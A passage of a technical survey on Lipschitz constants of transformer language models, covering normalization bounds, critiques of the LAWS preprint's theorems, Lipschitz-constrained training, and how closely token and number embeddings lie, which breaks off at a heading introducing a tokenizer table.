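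Many current models use gated feed-forward blocks, which compute two vectors from the input and multiply them entry by entry. The output can grow with the square of the input's norm, so these blocks, like attention, have a finite Lipschitz constant only when the input's norm is bounded.

A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for that token, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the final vector is the length of the fixed vector. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes this in arguing that the whole chain has a finite constant.

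Normalization has a finite constant even for inputs of unlimited length, but it can be large. In practice, layer normalization includes a small positive number $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Write $y = h - \mu$ for the vector with its mean subtracted and $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean. The Jacobian is then

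$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}\;\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{yy^\top}{d\,(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)}\right)C$$

The last two factors never lengthen a vector, so the local constant is at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is the largest scale parameter. With $\gamma = 1$, this bound is about 0.1 when the vector's entries have a standard deviation of 10, and about 1 when their standard deviation is 1. The bound is largest when all the entries are equal, where it reaches $\gamma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316 for $\gamma = 1$ and the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. Without $\varepsilon$ it would have no upper limit, as the formula in Luo and colleagues shows.

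RMSNorm, a simpler variant that many recent models use, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. It has the same worst case of $\gamma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, but reaches it for vectors close to zero rather than for vectors with nearly equal entries.

For a model that normalizes before each block, these pieces combine into

$$L \;\le\; \|U\|\,N_{\text{final}}\,\prod_{\ell}\,(1 + A_\ell N_\ell)(1 + F_\ell N'_\ell)$$

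where $A_\ell$ and $F_\ell$ are bounds for the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $\ell$, the $N$ terms are normalization constants, and $U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. Every factor has to use the same way of measuring a sequence of vectors. If the attention bounds come from the Frobenius norm, each one also brings in its own growth with context length.

### Why normalization rarely reaches its worst case

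With 64 normalized blocks, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and all other constants set to 1, the product is $(1 + 316)^{64}$, or about $10^{160}$. A network can reach this bound. Suppose every block returns its normalized input, so that each step computes $x + \mathrm{LN}(x)$. If $x$ has equal entries and $\beta = 0$, then $\mathrm{LN}(x) = 0$ and $x$ passes through all 64 steps unchanged. A tiny change to $x$ can grow by a factor of 317 at every step, so the local Lipschitz constant at $x$ is about $10^{160}$.

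Growth by a factor near $10^{160}$ is possible only for input changes smaller than about $10^{-156}$, because normalization limits how much each step can add. A normalized vector of width 4,096 has a length of at most $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$, so each of the 64 steps adds a vector no longer than 64. Two outputs can therefore differ by at most 8,192 more than their inputs did, and an input change of 1 moves the output by at most 8,193.

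Inputs from real text are also far from the point where the local constant is so large. The vector at each position contains the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, and these would have to cancel almost perfectly, layer after layer, for its entries to be equal. In models that normalize before each block, the standard deviation of these entries tends to grow with depth, so later normalizations shrink changes.

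This growth greatly reduces the product. If $\sigma$ is 1 before every block, the 64 factors again give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If $\sigma^2$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each block, the $k$-th normalization has a factor of $1/\sqrt k$, and the product is about 350,000. Amplification is most plausible at the first normalization, because embeddings can be small. Embedding entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common scale at the start of training, give a factor of about 49.

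These smaller figures apply only near inputs with the assumed standard deviations. A guarantee for a set of inputs needs a proven lower bound on $\sigma$ across the set. If the proof uses Jacobians, the bound must also hold for the vectors between the tokens.

### A bound from the weights alone

*LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) applies the product rule to trained language models. LAWS is a proposed system that sits in front of a model and answers some prompts from a library of stored outputs and low-compute approximations. It uses a Lipschitz bound to limit the error of these answers.

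Theorem 1 in the preprint provides the bound. Each layer has a factor

$$\kappa_\ell = \left(1 + L_{\text{attn}}\,\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)\left(1 + \|W_{\text{MLP}}\|\,\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

and $\Lambda$ is the product of these factors over all layers. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$ that first differ at position $m$, the theorem states that

$$\|F(s) - F(s')\| \;\le\; \Lambda\,|e(s_m) - e(s'_m)|$$

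where $F$ gives the logits. The attraction of such a bound is that anyone with the weights could compute $\Lambda$ from a set of operator norms, without running the model.

The proof does not establish this inequality for prompts that also differ after position $m$, because it introduces a difference at that position alone and follows it through the layers. The right-hand side of the inequality contains only the first embedding difference. If two prompts differ at positions 5 and 9, with embedding differences of 0.01 and 1, the theorem bounds the output change by $0.01\Lambda$, regardless of the much larger difference at position 9. For prompts of equal length, replacing the first embedding difference with the largest one at any position would repair this step.

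The lemma about attention has a more serious gap. It states that

$$L_{\text{attn}} \le \|V\| + \frac{\|Q\|\,\|K\|}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\,\max_j |v_j|$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The first term covers the value route and the second the query route, but nothing covers the key route, through which a changed token alters how much attention other positions give it. The query term is also too small. When a query changes, the scores change in proportion to the keys $Kx_j$, whose size depends on the input vectors as well as on $\|K\|$. The formula leaves out that dependence.

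The earlier example with one-dimensional tokens at 0, 10 and $-10$ contradicts the lemma. The formula gives $1 + 10/2 = 6$, but the true sensitivity at the zero token is 67. Magarshak mentions that a precise version needs an extra factor of $\sqrt n$, but with three tokens this raises the result to only about 9.7.

The normalization constant, by contrast, is larger than necessary. The theorem uses $\gamma/\varepsilon$, but $\gamma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ is enough. For $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, that is 100,000 instead of about 316. With 64 blocks and all other constants equal to 1, $\Lambda$ is therefore about $10^{320}$ instead of $10^{160}$.

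This excess can offset what the attention lemma leaves out. For one attention head of width 4,096 with $\gamma = 1$, Emadi's bound exceeds the lemma's by a factor of at most 256, which is less than the excess factor of 316 from the normalization. $\Lambda$ may thus exceed the true constant of many models, but only because the overestimate from the normalization happens to be larger than the underestimate from the attention lemma. The product also omits the final normalization and the matrix $U$, although $F$ is supposed to give the logits.

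Magarshak acknowledges that $\Lambda$ can grow exponentially with depth and is far above the sensitivity on ordinary inputs, and recommends calibrating the system on real data. Calibration could make the system more useful, but a sensitivity measured on a sample of prompts does not bound the sensitivity on other prompts. The repaired bound, the product formula above, would be valid but vacuous, because at $10^{160}$ it would be too loose to rule anything out.

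### Training a transformer to have a small bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers under a Lipschitz bound instead of bounding them after training. After every training step, they limited the operator norms of the weight matrices. They removed layer normalization, capped the root mean square of each embedding at 1, and divided GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also divided the attention scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$ and scaled the attention output by 1/3, which keeps attention's constant at 1 as long as its input vectors have a root mean square of at most 1.

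To keep the bound from doubling at each block, they replaced the residual connection with a weighted average, a design from earlier work by Large and colleagues:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

A block with constant $c$ now multiplies the bound by $1 + (c-1)/N$. If $c = 1$, the bound stays at 1 at any depth. If $c = 2$, $N$ steps multiply it by $(1 + 1/N)^N$, which is always below 2.72. But if $c = 101$ and $N = 24$, 24 steps multiply it by about $10^{17}$, so the average only limits the bound's growth with depth when the blocks have small constants.

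Large weight norms raise the bound by increasing each block's own factor and, without layer normalization, by allowing longer vectors, which make attention more sensitive to changes in its input. We therefore first calculate the maximum length the vectors could reach at each layer, then use these lengths to bound attention's sensitivity.

A transformer can have a small Lipschitz bound and still perform well on a small task. A three-layer model trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their best loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

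The trade-off was much harsher on internet text with 145-million-parameter models. The table gives next-token accuracy and the largest entry in any activation (an intermediate vector inside the model) over a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Limit on operator norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
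| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (standard baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The limits and bounds in the table use the root mean square of each vector and the maximum over positions. Matching the baseline took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as many training tokens.

The activations strongly suggest that this last bound is far above the model's actual sensitivity on real text, as Newhouse and colleagues themselves conclude. If no entry exceeds 160 in size, no entry can differ by more than 320 between two inputs. A ratio of $10^{264}$ would then need inputs less than about $10^{-261}$ apart, but two different 32-bit numbers are always at least $10^{-45}$ apart. The limit of 160 was only observed on one batch, so it can't replace the bound in a proof.

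The experiments therefore don't show how small the true constant of an accurate language model can be. The model with 21.2% accuracy has a small bound but poor accuracy, and the model with 39.5% accuracy may have a moderate constant, though this method cannot prove it. Better training could also reduce the tradeoff between accuracy and a small bound. An optimizer called Muon, which limits the operator norm of each weight update, gave both lower losses and lower bounds than the widely used AdamW across 2,400 runs on small image and text models.

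Some evidence suggests that lowering the bound also lowers actual sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause errors, the classifier with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes. They compared only one pair of simple networks without attention, so this is weak evidence about transformers.

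### Block bounds and measured amplification

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, provides bounds for parts of an existing language model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. BlockCert copies each layer of a model into an explicit form and records how closely the copy reproduces the original on a set of prompts. To combine the errors of the copies, Andric proves that

$$\|\hat F(x) - F(x)\| \;\le\; \sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

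where $\varepsilon_i$ now stands for the largest error of copy $i$ and $L_j$ is a Lipschitz bound for layer $j$. An error made in one layer passes through all the later ones, so the later constants multiply it, just as they would multiply the effect of a changed token. The proof assistant Lean checked this theorem.

For five of the layers, Andric used a verification tool to bound the feed-forward block over a ball of radius 1, which gave constants between 1,100 and 1,900. The attention bounds come from the weight matrices and lie between about 100 and 570. Since weights alone can't bound standard attention, these figures can hold only for inputs of limited length. Together, the feed-forward and attention bounds give a constant between $1.6 \times 10^5$ and $6.0 \times 10^5$ per layer. If the other 17 layers are similar, the product for the whole model is around $10^{120}$, so restricting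 the feed-forward blocks to a small ball isn't enough to make the product useful.

In an experiment on the same model, changes grew far less than the constants above would allow. Andric reduced the output of the feed-forward block in layer 15 to about a third, to see whether the model would refuse more harmful requests. The edit changed the vectors at that layer by up to 4.26 and the final vectors by up to 42.23, which is about tenfold growth over the last six layers. Constants like those above would allow growth by a factor of more than $10^{31}$ over six layers.

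The tenfold growth occurred for one kind of edit on a small set of prompts, while the product covers the worst direction at every layer, so some other change could grow far more than tenfold. BlockCert's certificates have a similar limit, since they record errors on particular prompts and guarantee nothing about new ones. Andric therefore treats the global result as conditional on Lipschitz assumptions that nobody has proved for the full model.

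### Architectures with small constants by design

Other researchers have tried to replace the components that make the product large. Luo and colleagues describe LipsFormer, a 2023 design that replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. CenterNorm's constant is $d/(d-1)$, barely above 1. LipsFormer also scales the vectors inside attention to unit length and multiplies each block's output by a learned weight that starts between 0.1 and 0.2. If each block has a constant of 1, the bound for 64 blocks is about 450 with a weight of 0.1 and about 117,000 with a weight of 0.2, compared with $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for ordinary residual connections.

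LipsFormer normalizes its weight matrices only at the start of training, so their norms can grow afterwards. When Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer on internet text, its Lipschitz bound reached $10^{130}$ and its accuracy was 30.1%.

A more radical design makes the residual connection itself unable to expand distances. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output instead of adding it and use the same matrix $A$ for scores and values. For a token $x$ attending to context tokens $y_j$, their layer computes

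$$x - \eta \sum_j P_j\,A y_j, \qquad P_j \propto e^{x^\top A y_j}$$

The sum is the gradient of a convex function, the logarithm of the average of $e^{x^\top A y_j}$, so the layer takes a gradient descent step on that function. Its Jacobian with respect to $x$ is $I - \eta\,\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ lie between 0 and the largest $|Ay_j|^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that maximum, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian lies between $-1$ and 1, so the layer can't increase distances. The residual rule gives a constant above 1 because it doesn't account for the minus sign. The same argument shows that the feed-forward block, $x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, can't increase distances if $\tau \le 2/\|W\|^2$.

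The constant of 1 applies to the attending token when its context is held fixed. Changing a digit earlier in the prompt changes that context. For such changes, Furuya and colleagues prove only that the constant is finite, and it depends on the depth and the set of allowed inputs. In a language model, the last token is usually part of its own context, so changing it also changes the context, and its single-token constant can exceed 1.

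Their main theorem shows that, on a bounded set of inputs, a large enough transformer of this kind can approximate, as closely as one likes, any function with a single-number output that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the attending token and a given constant $C$ in the context. This holds for any number of tokens. But the theorem doesn't show that a model with such constants can predict text well, or that training would find the right weights, and the work includes no trained language model to test this.

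### Larger models in 2026

Researchers have since constrained the weights of much larger language models, mainly to make training more stable. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) keeps weight matrices at a fixed operator norm and tests the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a network with 200 layers. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes several related methods and traces them to earlier work on Lipschitz-bounded networks.

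Limiting the norm of every weight matrix isn't enough to give a small bound for the whole model. The product also includes the attention and normalization constants, and each residual connection adds 1 to its block's constant. Even if all 400 blocks in a 200-layer network had a constant of 1, ordinary residual connections would raise the bound to $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. In the mixture-of-experts model, the jumps between experts can also rule out a finite constant over all vectors.

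Only image networks have reached this scale with a small bound for the whole model. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers with up to billions of parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. They use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The product of these matrices' norms therefore equals the norm of their product, unlike in the example of two maps that undo each other. LipNeXt mixes information between parts of an image by shifting it, which also preserves length, and avoids attention, which is hard to control in this way.

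The 145-million-parameter models of Newhouse and colleagues still appear to be the largest language models with an enforced bound on the whole network. *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October 2026, reports that no text or image transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image model for which researchers developed many of these methods.

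## Why close embeddings force a large Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a model's components gives an upper bound on its sensitivity, but for large models that bound is usually extremely large. A lower bound is much easier to derive. If two tokens have nearby embeddings and the model must answer differently depending on which one is in the prompt, its output must change quickly between them, so its Lipschitz constant must be large.

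### The two-point bound

Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$ that differ in one token. Let $r$ be the distance between the embeddings of the two tokens, and suppose the outputs are at least $\Delta$ apart. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, $\Delta \le \|f(s) - f(s')\| \le L\,r$, and so

$$L \ge \frac{\Delta}{r}$$

A single pair of prompts is enough to bound the Lipschitz constant from below. The argument assumes nothing about the architecture, so it also holds for mixture-of-experts models, whose output can be discontinuous. Because both prompts consist of real tokens, the bound applies even to the token-restricted constant, and therefore to all the larger ones.

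For a language model, what matters is usually which token has the highest logit. Suppose the right next token is "8" after one prompt and "9" after the other, and the model prefers the right one by a margin of at least $g$ both times. The difference $z_8 - z_9$ then goes from at least $g$ to at most $-g$, a change of at least $2g$. This difference is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has entries 1 and $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance the logits move. The logits therefore move by at least $2g/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2\,g$, which gives

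$$L \ge \frac{\sqrt2\,g}{r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $g = 5$, the constant is at least 14.1. The logits move by the minimum amount if the logit for "8" drops by 5, the logit for "9" rises by 5 and the others don't change.

A margin of 5 makes the right token about 148 times as probable as the other. The bound is much weaker if the output is the probabilities instead of the logits. Two lists of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so no pair of prompts can force a constant above $\sqrt2/r$, or 2.8 in the example, however confident the model is.

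The bound also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing by 10 before the first layer leaves the model's output unchanged for every text, but makes $r$ ten times as large and $L$ a tenth as large. Whether a constant of 14 is high or low therefore depends on how far apart the embeddings are.

### Adjacent digits and precision

Magarshak's preprint on LAWS, the system that answers some prompts from stored outputs, applies the two-point bound to arithmetic. In Theorem 2, Magarshak considers tasks that require outputs at least $\Delta$ apart for inputs whose first differing embeddings are within $r$ of each other, and concludes that $\Lambda \ge \Delta/r$. For arithmetic with "decimal precision $M$", the preprint sets $\Delta = 1/M$ and takes $r$ to be $r_{\min}$, the smallest distance between any two embeddings in the vocabulary:

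$$\Lambda \ge \frac{1}{M\,r_{\min}}$$

This bound shrinks as the precision $M$ grows, contrary to the preprint's claim that it grows. With $r_{\min} = 0.5$, it is 0.2 for $M = 10$ and 0.002 for $M = 1{,}000$. Higher precision here means two correct answers can lie closer together, so the output doesn't have to move as far.

Using $r_{\min}$ is also a problem because the closest pair in the vocabulary may be two tokens that no arithmetic task requires the model to tell apart. For a task about digits, $r$ has to be the distance between the digits' embeddings. As with the preprint's upper bound, the two prompts must also match after the changed token. The two-point bound applies to the true Lipschitz constant. It carries over to $\Lambda$, the product that Magarshak computes from the weights, only if $\Lambda$ is a valid upper bound, which the preprint's proof does not establish.

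Even after these corrections, Magarshak is right that LAWS can't certify its shortcuts for tasks that need high sensitivity, provided $\Lambda$ is valid. Its guaranteed error bound is at least $2\Lambda C_E$, where $C_E$ is the largest distance between any two embeddings. Since $\Lambda \ge \Delta/r$ and $C_E \ge r$, the bound is at least $2\Delta$, twice the difference between the two answers. This would hold even if the embeddings were far apart.

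A bound that does grow with precision needs a different setup. Suppose a model represents each of $M$ numbers by one vector, and all these vectors lie on a line of length $D$. The $M$ points leave $M-1$ gaps, so the smallest gap is at most $D/(M-1)$. If the outputs for neighbouring numbers must stay $\Delta$ apart, then

$$L \ge \frac{\Delta\,(M-1)}{D}$$

With $D = 10$ and $\Delta = 1$, the constant is at least 1 for 11 numbers, 100 for 1,001 numbers and about 100,000 for a million. This growth depends on $\Delta$ staying fixed, as it does when the model must choose between tokens by a given margin. If the output only has to copy the input's position on the line, $\Delta$ shrinks with the gaps, and a constant of 1 is enough for any $M$.

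A 2023 method called xVal does something close to this. It represents every number by the same learned vector multiplied by the number's value. Layer normalization would remove information stored in a vector's length, so xVal first rescales all values to between −5 and 5. The embeddings then lie on a line ten times as long as the learned vector. A thousand evenly spaced values are about 0.01 vector lengths apart, and a million are about 0.00001 apart. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that xVal can cover only a very limited range and precision.

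A few more dimensions, though, allow much larger gaps between points than a line does. FoNE, another method they examine, uses sine and cosine waves to place each number on several circles. Suppose positions on the first circle repeat every 10 units, on the second every 100, and so on. Two whole numbers with different last digits are at least 36 degrees apart on the first circle, a distance of 0.62 times its radius. If the last digits agree but the tens digits differ, the numbers are at least that far apart on the second circle. Six circles, one per digit, are therefore enough to separate a million numbers. If the whole vector has length $R$, each circle has a radius of $R/\sqrt6$, and the closest pair is about $0.25R$ apart. A million evenly spaced numbers on a line from $-R$ to $R$ would be $0.000002R$ apart.

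Kreitner and colleagues' own method, BitTokens, encodes a number as the bits of its binary floating-point form. A vector that stores 64 bits, each as −1 or 1, has length 8, and the vectors for any two different numbers are at least 2 apart, which is again $0.25R$. They prefer bits to waves because waves make addition easy but multiplication hard, not because of the distances.

Ordinary language models avoid the problem by using more tokens for longer numbers. Changing 3.14157 to 3.14158 can swap the same two embeddings as changing 7 to 8. Higher precision doesn't bring these embeddings closer together, so it doesn't by itself force a larger Lipschitz constant through the two-point bound.

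### How many embeddings fit into a space

A vocabulary has far more entries than the ten digits, and all their embeddings have to fit into the same space. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows by comparing volumes that some pair of embeddings must be close if the vocabulary is large enough relative to the number of dimensions.

Let $m$ embeddings in $d$ dimensions have length at most $R$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between any two. Draw a ball of radius $\delta/2$ around each one. These balls do not overlap, and all of them lie within a ball of radius $R + \delta/2$ around the origin. Since the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power $d$,

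$$m\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^d \le \left(R+\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^d$$

Taking the $d$-th root and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \le \frac{2R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

In one dimension this is $2R/(m-1)$, the same spacing as for numbers on a line of length $2R$.

Yehudai and colleagues then consider a task in which the model must output how often the most frequent token occurs. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two closest tokens, a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. For $n$ copies of $u$ the answer is $n$. If $v$ replaces half of them, the answer is $n/2$. The output has to move by $n/2$, while $n/2$ embeddings each move by $\varepsilon$, a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$ under the Frobenius norm. The whole-input constant $K$ must therefore satisfy

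$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt{n/2}}{\varepsilon} \ge \frac{\sqrt n\,(m^{1/d}-1)}{2\sqrt2\,R}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first expression is about 45. Replacing a single $u$ changes the count by 1, so the single-token constant only has to be at least $1/\varepsilon$, or 2.

The growth with $n$ depends on the output being the count itself. A language model writes the count as text, so when the count changes, its logits only have to favour a different token. With a margin of 5, replacing half the tokens in the example only forces the constant to be at least 0.63, because the input moves a long way but the required change in the output is fixed. Replacing a single token gives a larger lower bound. It changes the correct answer from 1,000 to 999, and if one logit comparison determines which answer the model writes, the constant is at least 14.1 for any $n$.

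The crowding formula gives no information about models of realistic size. Two vectors of length at most $R$ are never more than $2R$ apart, and the formula improves on that limit only if $m^{1/d}$ is above 2. For a vocabulary of 128,000, this requires fewer than about 17 dimensions. In 8 dimensions, the formula limits the distance between the closest pair to $0.60R$. In 4,096 dimensions, $m^{1/d}$ is 1.0029 and the limit is about $696R$. The formula also gives no information about the small models that Yehudai and colleagues trained to test how counting depends on vocabulary size, which had at least 16 dimensions and vocabularies of at most 512 tokens.

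Two statements in their paper make this hard to see. The theorem gives the growth as $\sqrt n\,m^{1/d}/R$, without subtracting 1 from $m^{1/d}$. This makes little difference when $m^{1/d}$ is large, but when it is 1.0029, subtracting 1 leaves only 0.0029. They also write, about a related theorem, that $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows. It actually approaches 1 as the dimension grows, and in that case the theorem rules out nothing.

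In high dimensions, a simpler argument gives a better limit. At most $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can all have negative dot products with each other, so any larger set includes a pair with a dot product of zero or more, and that pair is at most $\sqrt2 R \approx 1.41R$ apart. Random vectors come close to this limit. Yehudai and colleagues consider vectors whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with random signs, and show that the dot product of two of them exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. With 128,000 vectors (about 8.2 billion pairs) in 4,096 dimensions and $t = 0.11$, the expected number of pairs with a dot product above $t$ is at most about 0.28. Most random choices, scaled to length $R$, therefore keep every pair at least $1.33R$ apart.

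So the embedding space has plenty of room for today's vocabularies. If two embeddings in a large model are close, training either put them there or never moved them apart. Yehudai and colleagues argue that crowding makes a model's weights grow without limit, but at this size the number of tokens doesn't force that growth. Their theory also leaves out normalization, which can amplify small differences without large weights.

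Prompts can still end up close together inside a network. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) summarizes a result by Yu and colleagues about a single attention head that reads a long list of numbers. If the head's vectors have limited length and far fewer dimensions than the list has entries, the head must map some pair of lists with different correct answers to similar vectors. The two-point bound then applies to these intermediate vectors instead of the embeddings, so a later block with a small Lipschitz constant can't tell the two lists apart well.

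### Measured distances

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, measured how close together the input embeddings are in each of eight language models. For each model, they sampled 4,096 tokens and computed the cosine similarity between each one's embedding and that of every other token in the vocabulary, excluding special tokens such as padding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two embeddings of length $\ell$ with cosine similarity $a$ are $\ell\sqrt{2(1-a)}$ apart.

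For four of the models, the table shows the cosine between a token's embedding and its nearest neighbour's, and the distance this implies if the two embeddings have the same norm. The 99th percentile is over the sampled tokens.

| Model | Median cosine | 99th percentile | Distance at the median | Distance at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.51 | $1.26\,\ell$ | $0.99\,\ell$ |
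| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.30 | 0.58 | $1.18\,\ell$ | $0.92\,\ell$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.32 | 0.68 | $1.17\,\ell$ | $0.80\,\ell$ |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.81 | $1.02\,\ell$ | $0.62\,\ell$ |

Embeddings pointing in random directions would be about $1.33\,\ell$ or more apart, so training has pulled some tokens together, but not very far. The distances in the table are only approximate because embeddings can differ in length. But an embedding of length $\ell$ is at least $\ell\sqrt{1-a^2}$ away from any vector at a cosine of $a \ge 0$ to it, whatever that vector's length. So for 99% of the sampled tokens in Qwen3-8B, the distance to every other embedding is at least 0.86 times the length of the token's own embedding.

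At these distances, the two-point bound forces only a modest Lipschitz constant. An embedding of width 4,096 whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of about 1.28. A nearest neighbour at $1.26\,\ell$ is then about 1.6 away, and flipping an answer with a margin of 5 requires a constant of at least 4.4. Halving every embedding's length would double this lower bound, so short embeddings can matter as much as small angles.

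Jia and colleagues also added random noise to the embeddings of an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and checked whether the original token was still the closest in direction. The noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before another token was closer in half of the trials, because in 4,096 dimensions very little of a random vector points toward any particular neighbour. A change aimed straight at the typical nearest neighbour reaches the halfway point at only about 0.57 times the embedding's length. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for changes in every direction, including that one.

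*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compares the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open models and finds two groups. In one, nearly all pairs are close to a right angle. In the other, the embeddings are more crowded, with an average cosine typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the crowded models are tied, meaning they use the same matrix to look up embeddings and to compute logits, but some tied models are uncrowded. At an average cosine of 0.9, a typical pair of embeddings of length $\ell$ is $0.45\,\ell$ apart, about a third of the distance at a right angle, so the two-point bound is about three times as high for the same margin and length.

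In Guha's analysis, the nearest neighbours are often spelling variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". For most prompts, the right answer is nearly the same whichever variant appears, so these close pairs seldom force a large constant. They do when the answer depends on the spelling, for example when the task is to say whether a word starts with a capital letter.

None of these measurements gives $r_{\min}$, because percentiles over a sample of tokens can miss the closest pair. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plotted the Euclidean distances between all tokens in the output matrix, which produces the logits. The distances went down to zero for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, but not for Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B. Nielsen and colleagues expect similar trends in the input embeddings. Jia and colleagues had to exclude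 rows of almost zero length from their noise experiment, and the distance between any two such rows is also almost zero.

A tiny $r_{\min}$ makes the bound large only when the model must give different outputs for two tokens with close embeddings. If two unused tokens have nearly the same embedding and the model responds to them in nearly the same way, $\Delta$ is as small as $r$, and the ratio can be moderate.

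### Where number tokens lie

The figures above cover whole vocabularies, and the embeddings of numbers may be arranged differently. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated the list of embeddings for the numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token in Llama 3, as a signal and measured how strongly it repeats at each period. The measurements had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including GPT-OSS, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks.

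Periodic structure changes which numbers have close embeddings. Suppose an embedding consisted only of two circles of radius 1, with periods 10 and 5, and a coordinate that is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Then 7 and 8 would be 2.40 apart, 7 and 9 would be 2.24 apart, and 7 and 17 would have the same embedding. Real embeddings must also contain something that separates 7 from 17, such as a component that grows with the number and stretches each circle into a helix. But a strong period of 2 still increases the distance between consecutive numbers.

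*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a small transformer trained with implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes written working from the training examples. In the model's final layer, the ten digits lie on the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The order around the even pentagon is 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, so 0 is closer to 4 and 6 than to 1. The model's input embeddings also fit a small set of such waves.

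Magarshak's argument assumes that consecutive digits such as "1" and "2" have very similar embeddings. They may not, so the distance has to be measured in each model.

The periodic peaks can't replace that measurement. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period 10 is necessary but not sufficient for a linear classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding. The peak shows that numbers ending in 7 and numbers ending in 8 have different average embeddings, but the individual embeddings can vary enough for the two groups to overlap. This happened in an LSTM, an older type of network. Its peak at period 10 was stronger than that of a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear classifier read the last digit no better than chance. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear classifiers read the last digit almost perfectly, which is evidence that the groups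 are well separated but doesn't give the distance between any two numbers' embeddings.

Later layers also represent how large a number is. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that language models' ratings of how similar two numbers are combine numerical distance on a logarithmic scale with the number of characters that differ. Linear classifiers could recover both distances from the models' internal vectors. On a logarithmic scale, 998 and 999 are about 700 times closer than 1 and 2. If a model relied on the logarithmic component alone, it would need to be far more sensitive to tell 998 from 999 than to tell 1 from 2.

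Tokens seem to have similar neighbours in different language models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and finds that most tokens have very similar weights across models. Measurements on an open model may therefore suggest which token swaps to test in another model. They don't give the distances in that other model, because the weights stay the same when all the embeddings are scaled by the same factor.

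### How the tokenizer decides what a small change is

A one-digit edit doesn't always replace one single-digit token with another. The table compares a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token with one that groups digits from the left, up to three per token.

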